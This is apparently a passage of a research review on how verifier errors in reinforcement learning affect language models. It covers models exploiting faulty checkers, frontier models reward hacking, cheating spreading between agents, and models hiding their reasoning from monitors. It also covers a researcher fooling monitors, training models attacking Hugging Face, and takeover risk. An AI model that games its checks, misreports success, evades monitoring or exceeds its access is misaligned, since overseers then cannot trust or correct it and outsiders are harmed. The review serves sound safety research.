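In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%, a surprisingly small difference given that J was only 0.2 with the reversed rewards. Part of the rise from 4.8% may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which takes little information to learn. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, collapsed when rewards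 were reversed for 30% of questions, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

The harm done by a given error rate can depend on which errors occur together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with three unit tests each, and reversed test results in several patterns. One pattern reversed every result in a group at once. At error rates up to 20%, the average true reward late in training stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890, and at 30% it was two points lower. These figures are imprecise because only 90 problems were used for validation, and the 20% result is consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

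Reversing the verifier's results for individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score during training was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with group reversals and 0.900 without noise. J was 0.8 in both noisy cases. If all eight answers in a group are right and the verifier wrongly rejects all of them, the rewards are equal and the group has no effect. If it wrongly rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6, and training pushes the model away from a correct solution. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, reversing all its results flips the sign of every advantage, but correctly graded groups outweigh reversed ones as long as the rate is below 50%.

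Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the effect of faulty answer keys on training in which a verifier compares the model's answers with the key. They used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key. Earlier results from a dataset of this kind had suggested that training on wrong keys does almost no harm, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset, they found that 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with correct keys, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

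When the answer key is wrong, J varies by question. The verifier rejects every right answer, so b is 1 and J is −a, where a is the share of wrong answers that match the key. If the key is a mistake the model often makes, J is clearly negative on that question, even when the average over all questions is positive. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model's rewards were about two and a half times as high on the wrong keys as on the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. With random whole numbers as the key, a is close to zero, so J is too, and accuracy should change little. Yet it fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, which the J analysis does not explain.

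The figures mostly agree, although the two titles sound incompatible. With 10% of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks. Plesner and colleagues' model lost 0.6 points on its programming problems when 10% of groups had reversed results. Zhu and Kang report a loss of a little over three points on MATH-500 with half the keys wrong, close to what Lv and colleagues found with 40% of questions reversed. The tasks and models differ, so the match is only rough. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a few points matter and how random errors differ from errors that reward the same mistake every time.

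Natural errors can do more harm. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably recover the lost performance. This is some of the best evidence in the field for the value of measurement, because the models, the questions and the number of examples stayed the same and only the answers improved.

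### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and added one fault at a time. Both models began with about 20% of answers right or slightly fewer. After 500 steps they had these accuracies on new sums:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
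| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models learned to get around the systematic rejections. When a checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

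With the tolerant checker, the model had learned to give near misses by about step 50, and the false-positive rate was close to 100%. J was then close to zero, so learning stopped, much as Rad and colleagues' formula would predict if the error rates are updated during the run.

The collapse is harder to fit into that formula. The "python" checker never rejected a right answer, so b was zero and J could not fall below zero, but accuracy still fell to almost nothing. The formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of a reward, but here the model could earn one on any question, even with a wrong answer, by writing a pretend Python program followed by an invented result. Working through a sum earned a reward only about one time in five at first, so training strengthened the habit of writing pretend programs, and the model stopped doing arithmetic.

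"Certainly" did less harm because a model can open with that word and then solve the problem. Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each, they measured how common it was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "Reason step by" was common and tended to appear in worse answers. Rewarding it left accuracy at 2%, and the model merely repeated its instructions. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it was less than half as common, and training on the true rewards suppressed it before it could spread, leaving accuracy at 89%.

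The same fault had no effect on a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word "python". A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much it harms the trained model. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, allowing them on only one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the trained models were worse.

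Ordinary verifiers can fail in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which a model trained with an AI judge ended up answering with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, because the judge accepted it. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. False positives don't always lead to collapse. Incomplete tests for short Python problems inflated one model's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

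The most extreme proxies ignore correctness altogether. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer legal yes-or-no questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The answer was supposed to come last, and the model usually reached the length limit before giving it. When it did answer, on roughly 35 questions, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show that its legal reasoning survived, but most of the drop in accuracy clearly came from missing answers.

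### Which way real checkers err

Researchers have measured both kinds of error for only some verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* collects the following rates, from which J follows directly:

| Verifier and task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model used as a checker, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
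| Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak AI judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The last two rows use the verdicts of stronger AI models as the truth, so they leave out any mistakes the two sides share.

When answer matchers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. In general science, where the same answer can take many forms, they reject around half. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The rejection rate also depends heavily on settings, and four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

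Unit tests tend to err the other way, because a program can pass a few tests and still fail on other inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. In Rajan's audit, an attacking model found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. About 62% of the tests that a language model wrote for such repairs had the opposite fault and rejected the official repair.

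AI judges tend to accept the answers they check. Strange inputs can also fool them. Single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 model 6% of the time. Using several judges helps less than expected because they make the same mistakes. One study found that a panel of nine frontier judges gave about as much information as two independent judges.

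A judge's overall accuracy can hide a change in the direction of its errors. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, gave a 7-billion-parameter judge transcripts of AI agents dealing with customers. They used a small set of transcripts with known outcomes to rewrite the judge's instructions. Its agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly, but it passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with general instructions. That difference is only three transcripts, and nobody has trained a model with either judge, so the result is a reason to measure how often a judge passes failed attempts, but weak evidence of how much reducing that rate would help training.

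All these rates come from fixed sets of answers, but a verifier used in training has to grade a model that keeps changing. One AI judge working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. Stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so a J measured before training may be too high by the end, even if the model has not learned to exploit the verifier.

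### What better checkers added

More accurate answer matching has brought modest gains. xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that using it as the reward raised a trained model's score by only 0.8 points. The J analysis makes this less surprising, because a matcher with no false positives and 10% false negatives already has a J of 0.9, so even a perfect replacement would speed up learning by only about 11%.

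How a better checker is used also matters. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rechecks an answer only when the rules reject it. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another system that combined rules with a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 26%. Because TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, it can also add false positives, and its developers did not report how many.

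An AI judge's errors matter more when it supplies the whole reward. Plesner and colleagues had two judges predict whether each program would pass its unit tests, and trained Qwen3 8B on their predictions. The model started at 0.487 and reached 0.900 when trained with real tests. A 30-billion-parameter judge brought it to 0.871, or 93% of the gain from real tests, and a 4-billion-parameter judge to 0.704, or 53%. With the smaller judge, the model peaked early and then declined to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller one accepted were more often wrong. The experiment had only one run per judge, and each judge scored only programs from the model it was training, so the results show that the choice of judge mattered but don't prove why.

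In another comparison in *Checking the Checkers*, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A few points of accuracy may matter little to a developer whose judge is already above such a threshold, but a great deal to one whose judge is just below it.

Some of the largest benefits came from using a trusted checker part of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, which turned most of the plateaus into delays. The models still learned the trigger, but once every answer contained it, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward and no longer influenced training. Only the steps with the perfect checker still trained the model, and they rewarded correctness alone. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect check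 on every second step.

The placement of trusted checks also matters. Some researchers train models without an answer key by treating the majority answer in each group as correct, which often ends in collapse. In one experiment, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a developer found phrases that fooled an AI judge and retrained the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses in the original runs recurred. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so a single repair of this kind may not last as models improve.

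### The dispute over spurious rewards

In a well-known experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain, which seems to make spending money on a better verifier pointless.

The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse, and they largely disappeared on a newer mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

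- GRPO limits how far one update can change the model. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours answers the model already finds likely, and that this Qwen model does better when it falls back on its habit of reasoning in code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
- Chen and colleagues think the effect of the update limit is too small to carry a signal. They report gains in other model families too, and attribute them to the strength of the starting model.

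*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation with newly generated calculation problems, which no model could have memorised. With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved past the score it would get from the best of 16 attempts. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed at its original level or made small, unstable gains. This is good evidence that rewards need to be informative when a model has something new to learn. It does not establish why random rewards worked on the older benchmark, where familiarity with the problems and the update limit may both have contributed.

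The dispute matters to anyone estimating a verifier's value. If a model can gain 21 points from random rewards, comparing two verifiers on that model and benchmark may show almost no difference, even if one is far better. A fair test needs problems newer than the model and a comparison run with random rewards.

### The models and tasks behind these results

Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results each come from a single run. The reliance on Qwen is a weakness because Llama-3.1-8B has behaved differently. It collapsed under random noise that Qwen tolerated, but it resisted reward hacking after training on examples that led two Qwen models of similar size to hack.

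Some evidence comes from larger models, but only on tasks with short, definite answers. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and Zhu and Kang's database experiment went up to 685 billion parameters. The review found no training studies on verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, where the evidence comes only from audits of the checkers.

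## What rewarded errors do to frontier models

In the experiments with faulty checkers, models lost accuracy on the task that the checker graded. In the most capable models, one rewarded error can do more harm. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere, and agents that see its work may copy the cheat. The inflated scores also lead the developer to overestimate the model.

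### How often frontier models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks and looked for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring code or the set-up instead of solving the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. The difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because those tasks are harder. Both figures may be too low, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

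Misunderstanding the task does not explain most of this cheating. After o3 cheated in one case, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one optimisation task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended, though with 20 runs per prompt this difference means little. People who attempted METR's tasks for money also had a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way.

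Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several rates from 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* adds one for long tasks:

| Model and tasks | Cheating | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| o3, HCAST (2025) | 0.7% | all runs |
| o3, RE-Bench (2025) | about 30% | all runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of MirrorCode (rebuilding programs without their source code) | about 80% | all attempts |
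| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 63% | successful repairs |
| Models in METR's early 2026 assessment, tasks that take people over eight hours | at least 16% | apparently successful runs |

The rows count different things, so they do not form a trend. In the SWE-bench Pro row, for example, cheating means retrieving a known solution instead of working one out, and an AI auditor decided which repairs counted.

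### Whether the problem is shrinking

A fair comparison needs the same test for an older and a newer model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on tasks with no honest solution, where any apparent success must come from cheating:

| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
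|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every column and responded much better to instructions. Telling it not to cheat on coding cut its cheating rate by nearly half, while the same instruction cut Opus 4.6's rate by a sixth. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because most tasks do have an honest solution. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar improvement in December 2026, with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

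But the decline has not been steady. In June 2026, a year after the o3 results, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Research is also divided on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, and a benchmark of impossible tasks showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

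Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites work by Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began cheating on harder versions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. On a fixed test, then, the newest models probably cheat less than their predecessors. But people keep giving them longer and harder tasks, so cheating in actual use could still increase.

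### From cheating on code to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on what else changes when a model learns to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, outlines the design. The Anthropic team took a model from pre-training through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the company uses to train its products. Some models discovered cheats that earned a reward, and the team then examined how those models behaved in unrelated situations.

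Rogero recounts that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, none of which a coding test measures. A developer who valued a better test only by how many more programs it grades correctly would therefore miss much of its benefit.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which exploits enough shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit carries over to new situations. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, is consistent with the first claim. The researchers trained o3 on statements about what users wanted and what the grader would reward, then tested cases where the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. The experiment does not establish that the same habit leads to sabotage.

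Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the model was fixed. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. A model that cheats is then following its instructions instead of defying them. Researchers do not understand well why this works. Later work found gaps in it, and the Anthropic team recommends it only alongside other protections.

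Inoculation prompting weakens the link between a checker's errors and wider misbehaviour without making the checker more accurate. If the technique were fully reliable, the remaining reasons to improve the checker would be the original problems, such as rewards for programs that pass their tests without working.

Penalising the model whenever a monitor detects cheating is risky. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating the monitor misses, and OpenAI researchers found in experiments that models can learn to hide their reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR suggested using the monitor to find the fault in the scoring code and then fixing it, which is harder but removes the reward for the cheat.

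The size of the wider effect outside Anthropic's set-up remains uncertain. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with other training tasks. Misalignment was rare in their models, and the error bars were fairly wide. In reply to a reader, they agreed that this made it hard to conclude much from their test of inoculation prompting.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

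Cheating can also change the behaviour of models that had no part in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, each one a copy of a model working on a task. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming exercises contained a defective automatic test. The instructions prohibited agents from getting around the test but allowed them to report it. Agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' work.

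In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. If ten agents see the same accepted cheat, the expected number of cheats among them rises from 0.4 to 9.4. A single false positive therefore spoils about ten tasks, including the original.

Rejecting cheats did little to stop agents from cheating. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, nearly every agent copied it if the label said "accepted", and most still copied it if the label said "rejected". In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated. More accurate verdicts may not be enough if other agents can read the rejected work. Keeping that work out of the shared record might help more.

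Agents also kept cheating on a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After Vaid planted one violation, cheating in such networks rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, though warnings from honest agents slowed the increase.

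Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 trials and spotted the faulty test every time. The 94% figure does not predict how a company's own agents would behave, because all of the experiments used a test that was known to be broken and most also planted the first cheat. But even without a planted cheat to copy, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

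Less controlled cases look similar. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing mathematical proofs. One found a weakness in the grader. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

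In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents shared ways of cheating through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have had less influence than they appear to. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence of how such messages affect agents, because the researcher controlled what each agent saw.

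Errors can also pass from one model to the next through training data. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It happened to score answers higher when they mentioned creatures such as goblins. OpenAI used some of the resulting outputs to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. This error was harmless and easy to spot, but a less conspicuous one could spread the same way.

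### Inflated measures of progress

Developers use test scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release. Cheating corrupts those decisions as well as the training. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a striking case. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

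| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The strict method may be unfair to a model that could have solved the task honestly, and leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

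The same problem arises with ordinary pass rates. If a model passes a share s of its tasks, and a share c of those passes came from cheating, then

- counting cheats as failures gives s(1 − c);
- leaving them out gives s(1 − c) / (1 − sc).

If a model has a pass rate of 80% and 63% of its passes came from cheating, as in Cursor's audit, counting those passes as failures lowers the rate to 30%, while excluding them gives 60%. A developer who does not look for cheating will report 80%.

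Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose one training method produces a model that passes 60% of tasks, with cheating in 5% of the passes, and another produces one that passes 70%, with cheating in 30%. Without the cheating, the pass rates are 57% and 49%. A developer who goes by the raw scores adopts the worse method and may use it for every later model. That mistake could easily cost the developer more than the tests that led to it.

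The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds that an unintended solution makes an evaluation less valid whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or knew what the evaluator wanted. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair because they effectively penalise models that keep to the intent of the task. NIST cites Scale AI, an evaluation company that caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking the website that hosted many of the benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%. In another case, agents repairing software found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

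Scores can mislead even when models don't cheat. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, so a high rank on the index did not mean a model could do this work well enough. The shortfall probably reflects qualities that benchmarks leave out, though the tasks all came from one employer.

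METR has had the same difficulty. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities are still growing exponentially on some tasks, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks with automatic checkers is therefore a poor guide to progress on tasks without them, even if nobody has gamed the checkers.

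### Whether customers' complaints are enough

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported a concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Commercial pressure is a reason to expect a better outcome. Customers complain or switch to a competitor when code only appears to work, so developers have an incentive to find and fix the error. METR acknowledged this incentive in 2025 but noted that models from several developers were still cheating, which suggested that the problem was hard to solve.

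Some of the later evidence favours the commercial argument. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and laboratories that buy training tasks now ask for ones that are hard to game. Claude Mythos Preview's lower cheating rates are also consistent with the argument. In an assessment of incidents in which its models took harmful actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it suspects that improved training environments are responsible.

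But complaints work only for errors that customers can see. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or evaded monitoring. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A customer who believes a false report of success has no reason to complain until something breaks, and even then may not connect the failure with the model.

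The people harmed may not be customers. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, and the company found out only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system, and they went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. No customer could have complained before the attack. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits also failed to detect misalignment as severe as its own incidents later revealed.

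The evidence for Christiano's forecast is also incomplete. METR's *Progress Report* says that agents at the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Cheating to finish a task differs from seeking power, so estimating the probability of takeover from a rate of cheating requires further assumptions about future models' abilities and inclinations. However, METR expected more robust unauthorised operations to become substantially more plausible within months.

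Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior and left plenty of evidence in recent incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misconduct therefore gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might become more concerned if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

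Falling rates of cheating therefore support the commercial argument only if monitoring has kept up, and monitoring has known weaknesses. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the nearest equivalent to a model's written reasoning.

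Commercial pressure is therefore likely to make developers fix errors that annoy customers, but much less likely to make them fix errors that deceive customers or harm outsiders. A developer that spends on measurement only while doing so reduces its own expected losses will spend too little on measuring the second kind of error, because other people bear part of the harm.

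## Optimising less instead of measuring better

A developer whose proxy reward contains errors can keep it and optimise it less. The value of a better proxy is then its improvement over the best result the developer could get by optimising the old one less. Suppose unrestrained training on the old proxy ends with a true reward of 2, restrained training ends with 8, and training on a better proxy ends with 9. The better proxy adds 1, not 7.

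### Stopping early

The simplest way to optimise less is to stop training before the true objective falls. The overoptimisation curves of learned reward models are fairly flat at the top, so a rough stopping point is good enough, but finding one normally requires measuring the true objective. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true objective.

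They represent each policy as a point in space, determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space, as in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If policies were spread evenly in all directions, the validity ρ would equal cos θ, where θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's. An angle of 30° would then give a ρ of 0.87, and an angle of 60° would give 0.5.

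Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too, as long as θ is below 90°. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, and later turns take it further from the proxy's direction. On a stretch at an angle φ to that direction, each unit of distance adds cos φ to the proxy, if both directions have length 1. In the worst case the true reward changes by cos(φ + θ), which is negative once φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently once

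cos φ < sin θ.

The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. This threshold is 17% of the maximum when θ is 10°, 50% when it is 30° and 87% when it is 60°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of gain only falls during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

The rule can give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose θ is 30° and the path turns to an angle of 70°. The rule stops training because each further unit of distance would lower the true reward by 0.17 in the worst case, even though it would raise the true reward by 0.77 in the best case.

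Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems with known true rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these declines but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The researchers made their proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for ordinary proxies.

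If the developer's limit on θ is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Expert judgements can help estimate θ, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest treating the stopping point as a sign that training needs more information about the true reward. If new judgements reduce the limit from 30° to 10°, training can continue until the proxy's rate of gain falls to 17% of its maximum.

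The equivalent for best-of-n is to use fewer candidates or to choose among them less greedily. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this hedging. In its experiments, the true reward of ordinary best-of-n eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, while a softer version with a well-chosen setting reached the peak and stayed there. The researchers had a gold reward model for finding that setting.

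### Penalties for moving away

Training with a KL penalty of weight w ideally multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/w), apart from a common factor. A correct answer and a hack with the same reward therefore keep their starting ratio, so a model that initially solves a task 40 times as often as it cheats would still do so after training. But if the hack's reward is 0.2 higher and w is 0.05, the ratio shifts towards the hack by a factor of about 55, and cheating becomes more common than solving the task.

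Real training may not reach this ideal, and the evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a Llama model trained on the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The paper notes that Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty also slows training, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

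*Correlated Proxies* argues for a different penalty, based on a different definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, as well as models that have declined from their peak but are still better than where they started.

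The penalty uses the χ² divergence. To calculate it, take how many times likelier each outcome is under the new policy than under the starting one, average this over the new policy's outcomes, and subtract 1. If ρ is the validity on the starting policy's behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations of that behaviour, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

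If the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward as long as χ² is below 2.8 when ρ is 0.8, or below 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. Better measurement therefore lets the policy move further while the guarantee still holds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will meet the condition, but a developer who knows ρ can check whether a given one does.

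The χ² divergence penalises rare outcomes far more than the KL divergence does. Suppose the starting model produces a particular nonsense output once in a million outputs, and the new model produces it once in a hundred. This adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and 100 to χ². A χ² penalty therefore works for some heavy-tailed rewards where a KL penalty fails, provided that their variance is finite.

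*Correlated Proxies* also recommends comparing policies by how often they end up in each situation, instead of only by the choices they make. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

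The experiments in the paper allow a direct comparison between restraint and perfect measurement. Higher numbers are better, and the χ² column gives the better of two versions where the researchers tried both:

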